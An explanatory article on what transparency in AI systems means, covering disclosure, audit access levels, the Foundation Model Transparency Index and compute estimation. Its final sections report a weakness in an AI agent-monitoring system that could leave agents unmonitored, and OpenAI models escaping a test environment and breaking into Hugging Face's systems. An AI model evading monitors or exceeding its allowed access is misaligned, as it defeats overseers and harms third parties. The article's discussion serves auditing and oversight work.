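# Definitions of transparency in AI systems: disclosure, access and comprehension

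## What can be transparent in an AI system, and to whom

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can see how a developer built an AI system, how the system works, and where organisations use it. It is among the most common principles in AI ethics guidelines, and several governments have written some form of it into law. People agree much less on what it requires. Some mean disclosure, where a developer publishes facts about a system's design, data and performance. Others mean access, where outsiders can query, inspect or modify the system. Others mean comprehension, where people actually understand how the system works. Another view is that a system can only be transparent *to* somebody. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), for example, links transparency to the information that a person in a given role needs.

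Disclosure, access and comprehension do not always occur together. A company can publish a long report on a model without letting outsiders test it. Outsiders may also be able to download a model even though nobody understands how it works. Whether that is a problem depends on what a person wants to see and why they cannot already see it.

### What there is to see

Most current AI systems are built around a *model*, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application or a typed question, into an output. The function contains adjustable numbers called *weights*. Developers set these by running a training program that repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights are the same for every user and stay fixed until someone trains the model again. When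 a user submits an input, the model combines it with the weights in a series of steps, producing intermediate numbers called *activations*, which change with every input.

The human choices behind a model, and the data and test results they produce, can be public or hidden. People decide what the system is for, what it should predict and which mistakes matter most. They gather the training data and preprocess it by removing duplicates, filtering out unwanted material and filling in gaps. Engineers choose a training procedure, and testers produce evaluation results.

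For large general-purpose models, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its distribution, use and effects. Twelve indicators cover data acquisition, including the pay and location of the workers who produce the data, and nine cover computing, including energy and water. Only one covers open weights, meaning the release of the trained weights for download. Developers with open flagship models scored higher on average than those with closed ones, but releasing the weights evidently does not commit a company to revealing much else. Among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

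The index scores companies, but a person affected by a single decision usually wants to know why the system produced this output in their case. Explaining this depends partly on record-keeping. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term *traceability* for the requirement that operators log the right data while a system runs, since otherwise nobody can work out an explanation afterwards.

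Finally, a system's operator can disclose that AI is in use at all. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) records this as a separate definition of transparency, alongside a fuller one that covers algorithms, datasets, training and performance. Such a notice does not explain how the system works, but an applicant who does not know that a model scored their application has little reason to ask about those other details.

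### Why a system stays opaque

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) separates three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state agency hides how its system works to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people have not learned to read code and statistical models. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which may weigh thousands of variables at once, and human reasoning, which relies on a handful of meaningful factors. Burrell illustrates this mismatch with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's weights do not divide the task that way, so even an expert who can see all of them gains little understanding of how the network recognises a digit.

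Disclosure and access mainly address secrecy, which they remove or reduce when the developer publishes the facts or lets an auditor in. The other two sources of opacity are problems of comprehension. Lack of skill calls for teaching, plainer language or an expert who can act on other people's behalf. The mismatch between the model and human reasoning calls for a simpler model, or for research that translates a complicated one into terms a person can follow. That research often requires access, so the two categories overlap. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that no single transparency strategy is best everywhere.

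A survey on generative AI suggests how far disclosure can fall short when people lack the skill to use it. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's intended use, evaluations and limitations, compared with 73% of builders. Among end-users, 28% agreed that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The groups gave similar ratings to the importance of transparency. Participants answered for whichever tool they had used recently, so the gaps may arise because builders use better-documented tools. But system cards are typically public, so secrecy is a poor explanation for why so few end-users know of them.

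The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes treat opacity as a property of the AI system and sometimes as part of the situation of the people trying to know about it. Secrecy and lack of skill clearly belong to the people's situation, because a developer's own engineers may face neither. The mismatch is harder to place because it affects nearly everyone, including engineers.

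Different people need different information about an AI system. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a report on a discussion among industry, government and academic representatives in Singapore, distinguishes three groups. Users want a general idea of the system and somewhere to complain. Businesses that deploy a model need details of its data and structure. Regulators check whether the system complies with the law. According to the report, complete understanding is not always necessary. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, although patients needed to know the dose and the precautions.

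### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Authors often use *interpretability* and *explainability* interchangeably, and sometimes use *transparency* for either. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers use "transparency" as a synonym for explainability. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that published research also uses the two terms interchangeably, and finds two competing accounts of how they relate. In the first, a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain its outputs. In the second, every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation.

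Authors who distinguish explainability from interpretability define the terms differently. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), US standards agency guidance that is now under revision, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper, associates interpretability with *how* a model functions and explainability with *why* it made a particular decision, nearly the reverse of NIST's usage.

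A more consequential dispute is whether understanding the model is part of transparency at all. Mittelstadt treats how a system functions as a matter of interpretability, and uses "transparency" for how the people and institutions around the system design, test and govern it. Leslie's (2019) guide for the British public sector, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, makes interpretability one half of transparency. The other half is justification, meaning that those responsible can show that both the process and the outcome were fair, safe and ethically permissible. A company could therefore be fully transparent about a model that nobody can interpret under Mittelstadt's definition, but not under Leslie's.

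Many definitions of transparency blur the distinction between disclosure and comprehension by requiring both. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) tabulates seven definitions from across the literature. Six describe some kind of disclosure, and four of those six add that the audience must be able to understand it. A developer can disclose information by publishing it, but someone would have to check whether readers understand it.

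It helps to use *transparency* as the broad term, *interpretability* for the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal workings, and *explanation* for an account of why a system gave one particular output. Such an explanation can be wrong. A common technique is to build a simpler model that imitates the original and explain the simpler one instead, but Sanderson and colleagues caution that the result may not reflect what the original model does.

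### A refused loan

A small invented example shows how much each kind of transparency gives a person. A lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and approves the loan when that probability is at least 0.5. The model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted inputs:

log-odds = −1 + 0.04 × income (in thousands) − 5 × debt ratio

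Log-odds express a probability *p* as the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.5, so the lender approves whenever the sum is zero or more. The numbers −1, 0.04 and −5 are the model's weights, which statisticians call coefficients.

An applicant has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.3. The sum is −1 + 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.38, so the lender refuses the application. With a debt ratio of 0.2, the sum would have been −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, and the lender would have approved it.

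Suppose first that the lender publishes a fact sheet. The applicant learns that the model is a logistic regression on income and debt ratio, trained on the lender's own past loans. The applicant also learns that the model was right about 80% of the time on loans held back for testing, and that the lender filled in missing incomes with the median of 40. This is useful for judging the lender, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether income or debt was the problem, or by how much.

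An applicant can learn more by querying the model. If the lender's website lets people try out different figures, the applicant can hold income at 50 and lower the debt ratio. The answer is still a refusal at 0.25 but an approval at 0.2, so the applicant learns what would have changed the outcome, though only at this income. If the website also displays the probability, three well-chosen queries are enough to recover the formula, because it has three unknown numbers. An income of 0 with no debt gives log-odds of −1, an income of 50 with no debt gives 1, and an income of 50 with a debt ratio of 0.2 gives 0. This works only for someone who knows that the model is a logistic regression on those two inputs, which was on the fact sheet.

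Reading the coefficients directly makes that unnecessary. An extra 0.1 of debt ratio lowers the log-odds by 0.5, and it takes an additional 12.5 thousand of income to offset that. So this applicant could have got the loan either by reducing the debt ratio to 0.2 or by earning 62.5 thousand. But the formula alone doesn't show everything on the fact sheet, such as the lender's rule of entering 40 thousand when an applicant leaves the income box blank. Someone who earns 50 thousand and has a debt ratio of 0.2 qualifies, but if they leave the box blank, the sum comes to −0.4 and the lender refuses the loan.

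An applicant who understands all this can predict the next case. Under the formula, applicants get the loan if their income is at least 25 plus 125 times their debt ratio. A friend with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 0.1 needs an income of at least 37.5, so the applicant can work out before the friend applies that the friend will get the loan. Mittelstadt mentions a similar definition of interpretability, which requires that a well-informed person could consistently predict a model's outputs. This formula meets that demanding standard. It also has what the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called simulatability, meaning that a person can work through it from input to output in reasonable time.

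Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network of billions of weights, which uses the applicant's bank statements as well as income and debt. The lender can keep the fact sheet, with a new entry for the model type and perhaps a better accuracy figure. It can also keep the website, where an applicant may still find that a lower debt ratio turns a refusal into an approval. But the effect of debt may now depend on everything else in the statements, so that result may not hold for another applicant, or for the same applicant a month later, and three queries are no longer enough to recover the model.

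The lender could even publish all the weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, classes open-weight models with a disclosed architecture as transparent, and the network would qualify by that standard. Leslie explains that even a network with a hundred million parameters is a closed system of computable operations, a "mathematical glass box", and is fully intelligible in a strictly formal way. That helps the applicant very little. A person reading one weight per second would need about 32 years to read a billion, and there may be no single weight that represents the debt ratio. Chen remarks, about a similar loan refusal, that sending the user all the model's parameters does not help, although publishing them helped this applicant a great deal when the lender's model had only three coefficients. With the network's weights published, the lender still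 hides nothing and interpretability researchers can study the network, but the applicant can no longer work out the friend's case in advance.

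## Transparency as disclosure of design, data and performance

The lender's fact sheet in the loan example is a form of disclosure: the lender chooses which facts to publish, and the applicant accepts them as stated. Sanderson and colleagues define transparency in this sense as providing partial or full details of an AI system. They list the type of machine learning algorithm, the training and evaluation datasets, the training procedure (including any data preprocessing), and performance metrics such as accuracy on the evaluation dataset. A developer can therefore be more or less transparent, depending on how much of this information it discloses.

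### What a reader can check

A developer can sometimes state the type of algorithm in a few words. If a lender describes its model as "logistic regression on income and debt ratio", a statistician knows that the model gives each input a fixed weight, so a higher debt ratio cannot help one applicant and hurt another. For a large general-purpose model, a useful description would also give its size, its architecture, the kinds of input and output it handles, and any earlier model it was built from. Readers who know this lineage can test whether the new model shares any flaws already found in the earlier one. Seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 disclosed their model's lineage. The other six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself.

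An account of the training data should give its sources, size and coverage, so that readers can judge which people the model is likely to work well for. A lender that trains its model on its own past loans, for example, has no repayment data for people it turned away. An applicant from a group the lender has rarely approved therefore has reason to doubt the model's estimate, and doesn't need to see the records to know this.

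Evaluation data matter because a test only measures how well a model handles new cases if the test cases were absent from the training data. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 70.5% of 1,000 test questions correctly, but 300 of those questions also appeared in the training data with their answers. If the model gets 95% of those 300 right and 60% of the other 700, the total is 285 + 420 = 705, but its score on new questions is about 60%. Readers can only make that correction if the developer measures and publishes the overlap, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies did so adequately.

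Some steps in the training procedure look routine but change outcomes. In the loan example, the lender's rule for blank income boxes led it to refuse someone who qualified. If a developer says only that it removed offensive material from text data, readers can't tell whether the filter also removed, say, frank medical advice. If the developer names the word list or the filtering program and its settings, a researcher can run the filter on sample text to find out. Wan and colleagues therefore give separate points for naming each processing method, stating its purpose and describing how the developer carries it out.

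A good disclosure compares the model's score with that of a simple alternative and breaks the results down by group. The lender's model was right about 80% of the time on held-back loans, but if 80% of those borrowers repaid, a lender that approved everyone would be right just as often. Averages can also hide large differences between groups. If 900 of 1,000 test cases are long-standing residents and 100 are recent immigrants, the model could be right about 756 of the residents (84%) and only 44 of the immigrants (44%), and still be right 80% of the time overall.

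Readers have most reason to doubt what developers disclose about performance, because the developer picks the tests, runs them and benefits from good results. Publishing the test code and the exact prompts (the text that testers give the model) partly addresses this problem, since anyone who can query the model can then rerun the test. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them.

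### Telling people that AI is in use

Sanderson and colleagues' second definition of transparency, taken from the Australian government's AI ethics framework, is letting users know that they are interacting with an AI system. The definition covers both direct and indirect interaction. A loan applicant who speaks only to a bank employee, while a model produces the score, would be interacting with the system indirectly.

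Unlike the longer list, which describes the system, this kind of notice concerns a particular encounter and is either given or not. The organisation that uses the system is usually responsible for giving it, since the developer may never deal with the people affected. Either kind of disclosure can exist without the other. For example, a developer can publish a thorough account of a scoring model that a bank then uses without telling its customers. Sanderson and colleagues link both definitions to accountability, which requires that people can identify who is responsible for each part of a system.

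### From datasheets to system cards

Standard documents for disclosing facts about AI date from the late 2010s. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. The people who create a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses, the data behind it and its test results, with separate results for groups such as men and women or older and younger people.

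A short model card suits a model with one task, such as detecting smiles in photographs. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and companies sell them with filters, usage rules and additional software. Some developers responded with system cards, which cover the model and some of these additions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in 2023, described how the company combined automated classifiers with human reviewers to catch misuse.

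The documents that developers publish about their models can now be very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers, dating from April 2025 to September 2026. It lists the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, about two hours' reading for most people.

But a longer document does not necessarily cover more. Wan and colleagues conclude that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model itself. For its o3 model, OpenAI earned 80% of the available points for describing safeguards, 60% for describing risks, and none for describing the model's architecture, the properties of its training data or the computing behind it. The o3 system card also gave much less detail than GPT-4's on how OpenAI enforces its usage rules. A system card can describe tests and safeguards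 at length and still omit the data, which was the sole subject of datasheets.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measurement of disclosure is the 2025 index by Wan and colleagues, which still appears to be the latest edition as of December 2026. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point and comes with a definition, notes on what counts and a sample answer. A company earns the point for data size, for instance, by stating how much data it used to build its model. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. They settled the rest by discussion and then sent the scores to the companies, whose corrections and clarifications raised the scores by about ten points on average.

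A company can earn a point without making the fact public. If it does not know how much energy its cloud provider used, it can earn the point by admitting this and naming the provider. A company whose contract forbids disclosure generally gets the point too, as long as it is clear about the contract. The seven reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as the six that the team compiled from public material, partly because companies used their own reports to release new information.

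The 13 companies scored 40.69 on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The gaps were widest on the resources behind a model, where IBM earned all 34 points and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The table shows the share of available points earned in six areas by three of the companies, along with the average for all 13.

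| Area | Average | IBM | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Properties of the data | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing | 26% | 100% | 0% | 11% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Risks | 32% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The indicators on acquisition cover the five largest sources of each kind of data, including public datasets, licensed material, users' own conversations and text generated by other AI models. They also cover details such as the name of the company's web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Only IBM named its licensed sources. The indicators on properties cover the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any outside party has access to it, and whether it is described in enough detail for someone else to recreate it. Eight companies scored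 no points on the properties indicators.

Disclosure of training data was still weak in 2026, even among developers that let anyone download their models. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Fuller disclosure is evidently possible, since the same report describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code for its national model.

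The index also shows selective reporting. Twelve companies published evaluations of capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reason is commercial, since good capability scores help sell a model and a published risk could encourage lawsuits. A common list of indicators makes such omissions obvious, though it can't force a company to publish bad news.

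The average scores from the three editions, 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, are hard to compare because the method changed each time. In 2023 the team relied on what ten companies had already made public. In 2024 it used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the 14 that did so often included new information. In 2025 it kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and created the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some were deliberately stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, but it now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joining.

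So the 17-point fall in the average is a poor measure of how much less companies now disclose. Comparing only the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven of which scored lower in 2025, helps but doesn't remove the effect of the new indicators. The best evidence of a decline is specific facts that companies stopped publishing. AI21 Labs reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta stated the number of chips it used in 2024, but only their type and the total hours in 2025. These examples show that some companies have become more secretive, but not how common this is.

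### The case for disclosure

Much of disclosure's appeal is practical. A regulator or customer can specify in advance what a developer must publish, and two people who check the result will usually agree on whether the developer has complied. If every company faces the same list, anyone can compare them. Disclosure is also relatively easy to enforce, because an official can establish that a company has not published its data size without having to explain how neural networks work. A rule requiring people to understand a model would be much harder to apply, since nobody fully understands the largest ones.

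Disclosure also seems to depend heavily on companies' choices. In every large group of indicators about a model's resources, at least one company scored zero while another scored 90% or more. Wan and colleagues infer that current conditions neither force companies to disclose anything nor prevent them from disclosing almost everything. Measuring disclosure may itself encourage it. Another research team found that 11 of the 16 companies that made security commitments to the US government had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described such measures, some for the first time.

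AI agents are also making it easier to check what companies publish. Wan and colleagues had an agent built on Claude 4, a 2025 model, search for information about six companies. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed, while the humans did better on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check its findings. Agents have become considerably more capable since then.

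The case for transparency as disclosure is strongest for facts with an agreed unit, such as data size in tokens, and weaker for risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If a developer publishes a reassuring score on a test for such behaviour, readers will find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on the test. An indicator can show that a company published a risk evaluation, but not that the evaluation was good.

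### Guessing at training compute

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, shows why it matters when developers don't disclose a simple fact. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, explains why the public should care. AI can improve because companies use more compute or because researchers find better ways to design and train models. If compute is the main driver, progress can go only as fast as companies can build chip factories, data centres and power grids. Progress could be much faster if it comes mainly from better methods, which face far fewer limits.

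When a developer publishes no figure, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of AI models, uses two main methods. The one it prefers is to count the operations from the model's architecture and the amount of data. For language models, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model produces its output, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. But if the developer discloses neither number and an outsider guesses three times too high on both, the estimate will be nine times too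 high.

Epoch AI's other method estimates training compute from the hardware used. Meta disclosed that training its Llama 4 models took 7.38 million hours on H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the training used at most about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. But chips rarely run at full speed. If they averaged 40% of the maximum, the total was about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and if they averaged 20%, it was half that. The estimate varies this much even with an exact figure for chip hours, which most leading developers don't publish.

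According to Ritchie, Epoch AI's estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and half the models in the data, mostly the most advanced ones, have no estimate. Companies did not report their own figures for any of the leading models in her timeline.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Willison (2025) had noted an earlier correction, in which Anthropic told the author of a published article that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ model. The 2026 correction bears on Ritchie's question because, if Anthropic reached the frontier with less compute than people thought,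 better methods must have contributed more.

Kaplan's statement was a partial disclosure, because it gave an upper limit for "most" models instead of a figure for each. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have exceeded that limit. A company might also want to understate its compute, since some AI rules apply only above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But this motive seems weak here, because Anthropic has recommended lowering that threshold to 10²⁵, which it expects would bring more of its own models under regulation.

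A more general way to address the problem of interested parties is to have someone else check what they disclose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between serving customers, making models more capable and other uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Anthropic publishes figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. It also plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such metrics using internal systems and data. Verified disclosure depends on a form of access, because an auditor cannot verify a number without seeing the records behind it.

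### What publishing costs

Companies' most common reason for secrecy is competition. In the 2025 index, Anthropic's information is listed as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google withheld compute figures because, together with the number of weights, the architecture and a summary of the training data, they could help competitors work out its approach. The rule of thumb above suggests that Google has a point, since anyone who knows a model's compute and number of weights can estimate the amount of data by dividing *C* by 6*N*. Compute alone reveals much less, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much as a large model trained on little, so publishing it should do relatively little competitive harm. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage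 but thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

IBM's example suggests that some companies can disclose a great deal without much harm to their business. IBM even disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run. But Granite is a fairly small model, and IBM markets it to businesses as trustworthy, so IBM probably gives up less by being open than a company at the frontier would. One company that declined to take part in the index argued that this type of transparency is inappropriate for firms that sell to other businesses. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

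Wan and colleagues note that copyright litigation also discourages companies from revealing the sources of their training data. Several developers face such lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Lawsuits are costly for companies, but they give the public less reason to accept secrecy than trade secrets do, because the people who may have a claim are among those disclosure is supposed to serve.

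Sanderson and colleagues warn that disclosing details of a model's architecture, training procedure and datasets can help someone identify individuals in the data. Removing names may not prevent this, since an attacker can match the remaining details against other sources. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing a dataset's size and composition while keeping the records private, although readers then have to trust the developer's summary.

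The same details can help people attack a system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws on computer security, where most experts came to reject hiding a system's design as its main defence. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy can slow an attacker down, but they object to relying on it, because hiding a flaw doesn't remove it and outside scrutiny helps to find and fix it. To limit the harm from publishing a flaw, security researchers tell the developer privately first and go public after a delay that leaves time for a fix.

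That argument applies less well to people gaming a system. A cipher can be public because its key stays secret, but a credit score has no key, and an applicant would exploit the formula itself. The harm depends on what the applicant changes. Someone who learns that the lender looks at debt ratio and pays off a loan has become a safer borrower. Someone who moves the debt into a relative's name for a month raises their score just as much without becoming any safer. Disclosure therefore does the most harm when a model relies on signals that people can easily fake. Even then, secrecy may not protect the lender for long, since three queries were enough to recover the formula in the loan example.

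Sanderson and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes need to limit transparency to stop people from exploiting a system at others' expense. They suggest deciding who should receive which details, and letting a trusted auditor review the system when full publication is impossible. The lender could tell the public which factors it considers and roughly how accurate the model is, but give the exact weights only to the auditor.

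## Transparency as access, from black-box to white-box

When transparency is defined as access, a system is transparent to the degree that outsiders can examine it for themselves. An auditor who receives the weights of the lender's model, for example, no longer has to take the lender's fact sheet on trust. Outsiders with access can also investigate questions that the developer never considered or would prefer to avoid, and test cases that have not come up yet.

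### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. *White-box* access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (numbers showing how a small change to a weight or an input would change the output), and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

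*De facto white-box* access lets an auditor run any white-box analysis indirectly, for example through a remote interface, without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues class it as a very light shade of grey. *Outside-the-box* access gives an auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the model, which can include source code, training data, documentation and internal test results. A model card provides a little of this information, and complete training and testing records provide far more.

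| What an auditor can do | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and try to provoke failures by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use output probabilities to search for failures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use gradients to search for failures | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study internal mechanisms | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
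| Fine-tune the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review data, methods and source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copy the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The grey-box column describes a common arrangement in which an auditor sees output probabilities but no activations. Even this limited access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a certain question once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who sees only the answers must ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one at least once, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the interface also shows the probability of every possible word, the auditor can ask once and read off the dangerous answer's probability, 0.001.

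Deeper access can provide a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but finding no difference in those conversations doesn't rule one out in others. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics. This is stronger evidence, though a better classifier might still succeed. Fine-tuning can also show whether a model that refuses harmful requests still has the ability to fulfill them.

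Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, helps auditors trace a problem to its source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could find it because they had the data, and the weights of a model trained on that data would have been a poor substitute.

### Model access, information and time

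*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concerns tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. It separates model access, model information and evaluation time, because an auditor with excellent access to a model may still have only two days to use it and not know which tests the developer has already run. It then combines the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

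| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards and the model's written reasoning | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds all activations and gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to safety filters |
| Model information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings for tools and outputs | Adds a detailed breakdown of the data, full internal test reports and the design of the surrounding software |
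| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The bottom row refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that supports the EU's AI Act. Under the Code, companies should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't list what that includes, but it describes three standards that could count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each standard, based on their own interpretation. For AL1, they reason partly that the Code already requires companies to let outsiders study the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards after release, so giving evaluators the same versions before release should add little burden.

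They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where a decision to release a model depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly within companies' reach. The levels will need updating, since they partly reflect what companies already do. Any standard based on "best practice" has the same weakness, because if every company gives evaluators little access, that becomes the norm.

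Authors also apply these labels differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box unless the evaluator can also change the training objective. A report that an evaluator had "grey-box access" is therefore much less useful than a list of what the evaluator could do.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since an evaluator who sees probabilities needs fewer queries, as the one-word example suggests. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can fully replace another. An evaluator with a developer's entire dataset but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

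### What evaluators have been given

According to Casper and colleagues, all publicly known external audits of leading proprietary models as of early 2024 had relied on black-box access, sometimes with limited documentation. In 2025, evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is a quarter of the 20 business days in the EU Code and less time than even AL1 calls for.

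In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that in December 2025 most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users. Government institutes had more. OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test several versions of their safety filters, and gave them details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026.

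Access deepened in 2026 through *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first to March 2026, when an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could cause the system to misclassify agents' activity and probably leave it unmonitored. Outsiders could hardly have found this flaw by querying Claude, because it was in the company's infrastructure, not in the model.

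In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on this work. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The volume of material also led them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

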